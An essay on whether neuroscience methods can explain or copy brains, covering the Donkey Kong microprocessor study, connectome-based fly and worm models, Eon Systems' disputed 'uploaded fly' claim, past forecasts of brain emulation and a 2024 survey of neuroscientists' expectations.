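### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Of the 186 transistors that were each necessary for only one game, some were necessary for Donkey Kong. The chip has no part responsible for Donkey Kong, although these transistors could easily be reported as one. The game is a list of instructions in a separate memory, and the transistors do small general jobs such as adding binary digits.

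Suppose a transistor belongs to a circuit for subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first picture. Disabling the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a fourth game that subtracts that early. The original experiment showed that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor is specialised for that game. A neurologist could make the same mistake about an injured brain region when a patient fails one test out of three.

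### Objections to the test

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections as they learn. Software and hardware are separate in a microprocessor but not in a brain. Sejnowski concludes that methods suited to one won't necessarily work on the other.

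Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to understand. It has few parts, all of one type, with no randomness, and experimenters can record or disable any of them. This answers the points about complexity and noise, but not the one about software. Donkey Kong is a program running on a general-purpose chip, so no part of the chip is dedicated to it, whereas damage to the brain's visual areas does impair vision. Jonas and Kording grant that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than the processor. Removing parts probably tells researchers more about brains than about chips, at least about where a function is located, though that falls far short of explaining how the function works.

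Another objection is that starting up a video game is a bad experiment. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been carrying out the same arithmetic operation at every step. But they doubt that neuroscientists can do much better, since even a simple laboratory task requires an animal to see, pay attention and move at once.

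Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that the test also left out a powerful method, stimulating a few parts and watching what the others do. An experimenter could learn how one transistor responds, then a logic gate, then an adder. This would work well on the chip. A circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry has 17 inputs, which gives 2^17, or 131,072, possible combinations. At a thousand a second, an experimenter could try them all in just over two minutes, but would first have to know which 17 wires to choose. Benster notes that nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules like this. He describes an experiment in which young zebrafish swam more often after researchers destroyed an area they had thought important for swimming.

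A more basic complaint is that good scientists propose a theory and test it, rather than running every available analysis and waiting for understanding to appear. The neural processing expert Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that one small group's failure is not comparable to decades of work by a whole field that develops its own tools and theories. He compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers had plenty of data on how the planets move but did not know why. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) uses the chip study to raise the related question of whether examining the processors is the best way to learn about the processes behind behaviour.

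Jonas and Kording mostly agree. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had suspected the chip contained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, not to a lack of data. The study is therefore weak evidence against neuroscience as a whole, but much stronger evidence against the popular belief that larger datasets alone will lead to understanding. Researchers had a prior theory of the fly's compass, but for most of what a human brain does, they have no theory of what to look for.

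### Later tests on systems with known answers

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the chip to measure how badly such methods do. They disturbed one transistor at a time at many moments and noted which others changed almost immediately. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had a causal link. The links also depended on timing. One transistor affected many others at one moment but few or none at two earlier ones, so even a perfect wiring map doesn't show which influences are active at a given moment.

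They then tested whether several methods could find these links from undisturbed recordings. Standard methods, including Granger causality, had an average precision of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means every true link ranks above every false one. Rare links are hard to find reliably. A method that found 270 of 300 true links but wrongly flagged 5% of the other 35,700 pairs would produce 1,785 false links, and only 13% of the links it flagged would be real.

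Wang and Kording did much better with a neural network trained on known causal links from one half of the chip. On the other half it scored about 0.5, even for two games not used in training. It also beat the standard methods on simulated brain scans, but did less well when the simulated brains behaved very differently from those in its training data. To use it on a living brain, researchers would first have to establish many causal links there to serve as training examples. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the chip among the systems for testing methods of inferring causes.

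Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried to improve the removal experiment using a small network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, so a faulty part can do more harm than a missing one.

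Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's average effect, known as its Shapley value. Suppose two parts can each do a job alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who removed only one part at a time would conclude that both were useless. If the parts are instead added to an empty system one at a time, the first adds the whole ability and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each part half the credit. Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure. The number of combinations again makes this method difficult. Testing just the pairs of transistors in the 6502 would take more than six million experiments.

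Trained networks are more like brains than the chip is, in that nobody designs their inner workings in detail, but researchers have full access to them. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often recognise what a component responds to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes it as valuable. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's researchers inspect activity inside their models to find reasoning that the models do not write down and to learn why a model misbehaved. But nobody can explain a large model as completely as an engineer can explain the 6502. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for full understanding but now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in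 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar move at Google DeepMind away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". These changes do not prove that full understanding is impossible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers have not agreed on which networks to study in depth, the way biologists agreed on the fruit fly, and that agreeing would help them catch explanations that only seem to work.

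### Failing to find algorithms that are there

The 6502 is a computer even in the narrow sense, and its designers gave it procedures for adding and for carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording had complete, noiseless data, but the standard methods still did not reveal those procedures. So failing to find algorithms in a brain, or in Cobb's lobster neurons, is poor evidence that none exist. This helps defenders of the computer view only a little, because Kurzweil's 2005 plan would still need a way to find the algorithms.

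The chip is a more encouraging example for efforts to copy a brain. Jonas and Kording could not have done their study without a working copy of the chip, though Communications of the ACM presented the study as a sign that scientists are far from duplicating a brain in electronics. The simulator runs Donkey Kong because it contains the wiring and the rule that each transistor follows, and none of their analyses contributed to it. This illustrates Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that copying a brain needs little understanding of the whole system.

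However, the copy depended on knowing how the parts work. Every transistor on the map follows one well-understood rule, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The microscope images also missed a layer of the chip, so the Visual6502 team inferred another 1,018 transistors, more than a fifth of the total, from the layout of the rest. They could do that because engineers know how such circuits normally fit together. Nobody yet knows enough about brain tissue to infer that large a share of its parts.

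## Brain models built from wiring diagrams

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Hundreds of scientists had worked on it for six years, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. Several groups have tried to simulate the fly's brain the way the Visual6502 team simulated the chip, by adding a rule for how the parts behave to a map of how they connect. Their models are the best test so far of Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that people could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole.

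### From a map to a running model

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a list of neurons and the number of synapses each one makes onto each of the others. Researchers can't simulate a brain from this list alone, because it doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly it does so, or how that cell combines its inputs.

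Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps as simply as they could. They treated each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical signal that other researchers' software had predicted for it from the microscope images. They assumed that all synapses are equally strong. They gave all 127,400 neurons in their version of the map the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule, which is much cruder than the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

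Under this rule, a neuron's voltage v rests at −52 millivolts, and incoming spikes change a second quantity, the input g, which pulls the voltage away from rest:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

Time is in milliseconds, and g shrinks to a little over a third of its value every 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets to −52 millivolts. Each spike adds 0.275 millivolts per synapse to the receiving neuron's g if the spiking neuron is excitatory, or subtracts the same amount if it is inhibitory.

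Suppose one neuron makes 100 excitatory synapses onto another. A single spike adds 27.5 millivolts to g, but g fades so quickly that the receiving cell's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, peaking about 9 milliseconds later. The cell needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. If a second excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto the cell spikes at the same moment, the two together would raise the voltage by 8.7 millivolts, so the cell fires. If the second neuron is inhibitory, their effects cancel out.

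Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number themselves, the figure of 0.275. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the neuron controlling a particular feeding muscle to about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map, the predicted chemical signals or earlier work on flies. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical junctions between them, and neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells the releasing neuron does not touch. It also assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it.

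### What the fly's wiring predicted

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The largest segment of the proboscis lifts when a motor neuron called MN9 fires. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

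They also tested the model against live flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis lift, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no" for every type would have been right 87% of the time, because only 14 types lifted the proboscis. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of those 14, with one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding these 106.

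Some of the correct predictions were surprising. In the model, a group of taste neurons that respond to low levels of salt, among other things, inhibited feeding, though not enough to stop a response to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. The model did equally well on a circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group activated the cell strongly, both in the model and in recordings from flies, although the wiring map alone suggests that both groups would activate it. The second group probably also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

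That is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind. Nobody programmed in how the circuit works, and the right behaviour emerged from local rules. But Shiu and colleagues chose circuits whose sensory and motor neurons biologists had already identified, and they do not trust the model's exact firing rates. Most of the model's mistakes involved things the map lacks. It failed on one cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, and on another that probably works by silencing an inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in the model because that neuron is already silent. The results also depend on assumptions about chemistry. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and when the team made it excitatory throughout the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

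### Wiring combined with a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used training to estimate what the wiring diagram leaves out. Their model of the part of the fly's brain that detects movement has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They let the strength of a synapse depend on the types of cell it joins, and gave each type its own resting voltage and speed of response. Because cells of the same type share these settings, the model has 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million.

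To find these numbers, the team fed video clips into the model's light-sensitive cells and trained it to estimate how everything in the picture was moving. They used no recordings of fly neurons in training, so they could check the result against them. Biologists already knew, for 32 kinds of cell, whether each responds more to brightening or to dimming light. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model, and the typical prediction of the ten best was right for all 32. These versions also identified the two families of cells that first detect the direction of movement in real flies. Overall, the predictions largely agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

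The team needed both the wiring and the training task. With the real wiring but random settings, the model predicted responses to brightness well and responses to direction badly. Even with both, the 50 versions of the model did not always give the same result. One type of cell responds to upward movement in real flies, but in some versions it responded to downward movement. Those versions had an average error of 5.316 on the training task, against 5.297 for the correct ones. Without recordings from that cell, the team could have identified the correct versions only by this difference of less than half a percent.

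Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial networks where they knew every neuron's true activity. When they predicted activity using only which neurons were connected, the typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 in networks with 80%. This is encouraging for modeling brains, where most neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others. But the method requires people to know what a circuit is for, and they don't yet know that for much of the human cortex, as they do for the fly's motion detectors.

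### Where a worm's wiring misleads

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* ought to be easier to model than a fly, because it has 302 neurons and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread between its neurons. They held worms still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds with light, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating the first neuron reliably affected the second.

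They compared these measurements with a model built from the connectome. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs, the model predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average every time would have. When they let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, the fit improved but was still poor.

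One reason is that worm neurons also signal without synapses. The neuron RID releases neuropeptides, and three types of cell respond strongly to it although the wiring map shows only weak, roundabout routes from RID to them. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, these responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, some in less than a second. The wiring model fitted the mutants better than it fitted normal worms, though still not well.

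The comparison may exaggerate the problem. The worms carried so many added genes that they crawled much more slowly than normal, and the model relied on timing assumptions that could be wrong. Neuropeptides may also matter less in large brains, where they have further to drift.

The worm and fly results also conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams asked different questions. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a strong pathway from a known sense to a known muscle switches on, while Randi's team asked how large the response is between every pair of neurons. A wiring diagram can be good enough to answer the first question but useless for the second. An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense would have to do well on both, because its internal states, not only its outputs, have to match the brain's.

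### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, while the activity of a simulated brain is shown beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes him calling the fly "a real uploaded animal".

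Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted two days after Andregg's claim, is much more careful. It describes a combination of existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, with input from Lappalainen's model of vision. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers built from X-ray scans.

The parts work in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. If the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs, and the program reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One neuron sets forward speed, two steer, and others start cleaning or feeding. Separate controllers turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

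A real fly has over a thousand neurons carrying signals down from the brain, so Eon's program uses only a tiny part of the brain's output. Eon Systems acknowledges that its engineers chose "somewhat arbitrarily" how strongly each signal affects the body, and that the visual activity is "decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does. The program largely leaves out learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

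*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the main objection, which is that the brain model issues something like "go forward" or "turn left" and a controller that can already walk carries out the command. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. Someone could replace the whole brain model with a short script that makes the body clean itself when dusty, eat when it touches sugar and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same.

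Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body like this can hide a brain model's errors, because the body's controllers turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step. It also points out that the glowing activity in the video comes from the vision model, while a different model chooses the actions. The vision model is a typical circuit assembled from samples, so it does not describe any particular fly. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that "the fly does not fly" and that Eon should have compared its fly with real data.

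Andregg cited "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining it. The number matches the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. Those predictions were about what particular neurons do in feeding and cleaning, and no one had measured the virtual fly's behaviour against a real fly's.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu concedes that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg told The Verge that he stood by the word "uploaded", but that there are levels of uploading. By that definition, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and so is any other model that uses real wiring, which makes the word nearly useless for judging progress.

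### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington replied with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

The fly's body had 148 sensors reporting the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, without distinguishing touch neurons from smell neurons. They kept these connections and those inside the worm's nervous system fixed. They trained only an artificial network that converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 simulated motors that moved the fly's six legs. The training used deep reinforcement learning,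 a kind of automated trial and error, and rewarded movements resembling those of real flies.

The sphinx walked very realistically, with coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless because nobody can learn anything about worms or flies from it.

As the legs swing during a step, their sensors send rhythmic signals into the worm's neurons, which respond with rhythms of their own. Let x be the stage of the step, from 0° to 360°. If one motor neuron's activity follows cos(x) and another's follows sin(x), adding them in the right proportions gives a wave that peaks at any chosen stage, just as the fly's compass adds two waves to get a new direction. The output network can therefore learn to produce the timing that each joint needs as long as it receives varied rhythms, and the source of those rhythms hardly matters.

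Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, which may be true, but they didn't test it. eLife published the study with its reviews in August 2026, calling the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but asking for more extensive analysis. One reviewer wanted to see the worm's connections shuffled or replaced. Two others noted that a crawling worm also produces rhythms, so its wiring might have contributed to the result. One of those two doubted that the approach would work as well for a task such as navigating by sight.

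Shiu's 2024 study did include a control of this kind, and shuffling the connections almost always stopped the model from working. That paper is therefore much better evidence that a fly's wiring matters than the video Eon made with the same model.

### How to tell a copy from an imitation

The sphinx shows that realistic behaviour is not evidence that anyone has copied a brain, at least when a trained network or a ready-made controller connects the brain to the body. No neuron in the sphinx does the job of any neuron in a fly. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it simulates a fly's walk without emulating any part of the fly, so forecasters of brain emulation cannot use lifelike movement to measure progress. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network that was trained on the movements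 of real flies, without using a connectome.

Better tests compare the model's internal workings with a real fly's. Carboncopies Foundation proposes checking whether a supposed copy has the same internal compass as a real fly and whether it carries one individual's memories. Experimenters can also silence the same neuron in the model and in a live animal, as Shiu's team did, and see whether the effects match. Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was nonsense, but one of eLife's reviewers asked whether, if they had used a fly's brain with sensible inputs, they could have told from the results alone that the model was meaningful. No one has the recordings needed to answer that for most of the brain.

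### What larger brains would need

Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues conclude in a 2025 report that brain models are limited mainly by the available data. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with enough precision to see single spikes. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain or about half of a worm's neurons. They typically take between 1 and 30 images a second, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Researchers also rarely have a wiring map and recordings from the same animal.

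Mapping has improved faster than recording. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost at present prices could be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain is also a cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the whole, and people had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

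The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers estimate that just mapping the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

Computing speed is a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-sized model with simple neurons needs about 10^14 operations a second, which a single modern chip can manage. But that chip has less than a third of the memory required, and moving data between many chips fast enough is difficult.

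More seriously, researchers do not agree on what to measure. Electrical junctions, particular proteins, neuropeptides and the brain's non-neuronal cells might all be essential, or some of them might make no difference. Participants in the Oxford workshop had already disagreed about which details a model can leave out, and eighteen years of better microscopes had not settled the question. Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle it by experiment, collecting wiring, chemistry and recordings from the same worms, fish and flies until someone can predict how a neuron behaves from its structure. They would then apply what they learned to mammals, whose brains are too big to record completely. The fly and worm models suggest that researchers still lack much of what engineers would need to know about a brain's parts.

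### The body and the life history

Shiu's results conflict with Epstein's claim that a snapshot of a brain would mean nothing outside its own body. The model was built from a map of a dead fly's brain and had no body, yet it predicted which neurons would make other, living flies feed. But flies' brains are much more alike than people's, so the results leave open how much a scan of one person's brain would reveal about another's.

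A weaker version of the claim is still true, which is that anyone copying a brain has to know which nerve fibre goes to which muscle and what each sensor responds to. Brunton and colleagues argue that even an accurate brain joined to an accurate body is meaningless if the connections between them are wrong. Nobody has yet identified all the thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the fly's connectomes. Doing so is more work than copying a brain alone, but it is ordinary anatomy and does not require the original body.

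Life history is harder for these models to capture. A fly's past affects it through hunger, hormones, recent experience and learning, and the models largely omit all of these. Steven Rose's point about life history, which Epstein borrows, is therefore correct about them. Some of the missing information may already be in the wiring, since learning can change synapses, but researchers did not look for it when they tested the fly models. They could do so by teaching a fly to avoid a smell, mapping its brain, and checking whether a model built from that map also avoids the smell.

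## How the forecasts have fared, and what surveyed neuroscientists expect

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that researchers would understand how every region of the human brain works within two decades. Around 2013 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a European project would simulate a whole human brain, cell by cell, within ten years. Both deadlines have passed, and neither forecast has come true. Critics of the computer metaphor sometimes cite such failures as evidence for their view, as Epstein did with Markram's project in 2016. But a forecast about the brain can fail because of missing data, weak methods or poor management as well as a false theory, and only a false theory would make it pointless to wait longer.

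### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil gave separate dates for hardware, brain science and machine intelligence, which makes his record easier to judge. He was about right in expecting supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010. In 2008 they reached 10^15 operations a second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and in 2011 they reached 10^16, the figure Kurzweil used. His date for personal computers, about 2020, was too early. A top graphics card of that year performed around 3.6 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second, roughly a thirtieth of Carlsmith's figure.

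Kurzweil's forecasts about brain science were wrong in large part because the data he expected didn't arrive. He expected the resolution of brain scanning to keep doubling every year, which would have improved it a millionfold in twenty years. Scanners for living people have improved far less than that. Recordings of single neurons have improved faster, but still not at the pace he expected. Max Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that researchers in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, and can now sample a million cells about 20 times a second. The number of samples per second has therefore grown 20,000-fold in about forty years, doubling every 2.8 years. Sampling all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would take another 860,000-fold increase. At the same pace, researchers would reach that around 2080, if they find a way to record deep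 inside a large brain.

Better scanners would probably not have been enough to meet the forecast on time. Jonas and Kording had perfect data on their chip, but still learned little about how it works from the usual methods. We can't tell from the missed forecast whether a false computer metaphor also contributed, because researchers who lacked both the data and the methods would have failed either way.

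Kurzweil came much closer on what machines would be able to do. Language models now do a great deal of what he expected of software by the mid-2020s, and they already pass short versions of the Turing test, his milestone for 2029. But their makers trained them on text rather than extracting their software from brains, as he had predicted.

### The record of the compute yardstick

Forecasts based on how much computing power intelligence needs have fared better than forecasts that neuroscientists would explain the brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a short history of the computing-power forecasts. In 1988 Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted around 2000 that it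 would arrive in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would have said.

That verdict is a little premature, since it depends on AGI arriving roughly when the AI Futures Project expects it. Moravec's first date was plainly too early, but more recent forecasts of this type seem to have been too late. The AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson built a model that kept Cotra's way of estimating the computation needed and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was right that growth in computation would drive progress, though its author had found the idea deeply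 unintuitive in 2020.

None of this confirms that Carlsmith's or Cotra's figures for the brain are correct. If growth is fast enough, a forecaster can get an accurate date from a bad estimate of the brain, because a tenfold error shifts the date by only a few years.

### Markram's promise of a simulated human brain

The European Union launched Markram's Human Brain Project in 2013 and promised it €1 billion. The project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that many scientists thought the aim far-fetched from the start. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the project would have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

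The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain, but its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications by more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions. They made an atlas of about 200 brain regions and used it to identify six areas of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. They also built a model of the hippocampus's CA1 region with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A human brain has around 17,000 times as many neurons as the model. Another group built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start, and recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test them.

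Opinions of this work differ. A panel of independent experts praised the atlases and simulation tools, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS itself took over those tools. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who belonged to the project, told a reporter, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

Poor management explains part of the outcome. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut most of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the committee with a larger one. Markram says the dispute was about funding, and that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite behind a single vision. The research sped up after 2016, but the separate groups were never fully integrated.

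Even with better managers, Markram's project would have lacked a wiring diagram of the human brain. Enough computing power for a crude simulation did arrive almost on his schedule. In 2024, a year after the deadline, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, taking ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. Schons calls it the closest thing yet to a true model of a human brain. But the researchers had to guess how the neurons connect. They worked from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

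The physicist Fred Wolf, who left the project, complains that ten years of work produced no conceptual breakthrough, and the neuroscientist David Hansel says it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. People made a similar criticism of the chip study. This criticism applies to the project's stated aim of understanding the brain. Running a copy of the brain depends less on theory but even more on the data.

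Epstein presented the project as an example of where the computer metaphor leads. The metaphor may have helped Markram persuade officials, but it does not explain why he failed. He planned to rebuild the brain from its cells, which would require computers to calculate what cells do but would not require brains to follow algorithms. He had no map of the cells' connections, so he would have missed his date whether or not Epstein is right about the metaphor.

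### The pessimists' dates

Some neuroscientists have given much later dates. Eric Kandel, who traced the sea slug's reflex, has spoken of a hundred years. Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, wrote in 2015 that it would take "centuries" just to work out how the brain's neurons connect, according to Epstein, who cites him with approval. Cobb also expects a theory of the human brain to take centuries.

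These forecasts are compatible with the view that the brain computes. Miller, who builds mathematical models of the cortex for a living, is pessimistic because of the size of the job, and someone could share his pessimism while thinking that brains are computers in every sense Richards and Lillicrap intend.

Nobody can check Kandel's date for a long time, but Miller's already looks too late. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and that correcting the computer's mistakes by hand would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Schons, who thought emulation absurd when he read those figures, now thinks the whole mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. He gives three reasons: chemists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary microscopes can trace it, neurons can carry coloured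 protein labels, and a Google program has cut the need for human correction about 80-fold. A human brain is roughly a thousand times larger, which suggests about $100 billion for the first map. Governments and companies have spent as much on other projects, and the map would not take centuries.

Miller might answer that a list of connections is the easy part. The worm and fly models support this, since their makers already had the connections.

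### What neuroscientists think a memory is made of

In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists on these questions between August and October 2024. They wrote to researchers who had published on engrams, and 33 of the 273 they could reach replied. They also wrote to 3,830 people who had presented work at Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied.

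According to a well-known 2016 review, there was a "clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues later asked neuroscientists whether long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details inside cells. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed, though some of the rest would side with Gallistel.

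Respondents agreed less on the more practical question of what a researcher would have to measure to read a memory from a motionless brain. Given a list of features from large to small, most thought that the types and positions of individual molecules would matter in at least some cases. The atomic level was the only one that most of them said could be ignored. Many of those who think that memories lie mainly in the connections therefore do not think that a map of the connections would be enough to read them.

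About 46% of respondents agreed that someone could, in theory, read a non-trivial memory, such as the way through a maze, from a complete snapshot of a brain down to its molecules, while 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed to read the memory, 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. This is close to Epstein's point about life history, so it is hardly a fringe opinion. Only about 5% said the question was misconceived, as Epstein probably would have.

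Respondents next considered a more concrete case, in which technicians fix an animal's brain with chemicals and then cool it for storage, and the procedure works perfectly. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. Few answers were near the median. They clustered around 10% and 75%, and self-described memory experts were no more likely to fall on one side than the other. Respondents also tended to think their colleagues would answer much as they did, which suggests that many do not know how divided their field is.

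### When they expect a brain to run on a computer

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation much as Sandberg and Bostrom do. They then asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
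| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for humans are less precise than they look, because respondents had to pick from a fixed list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150, 2200 and "Never".

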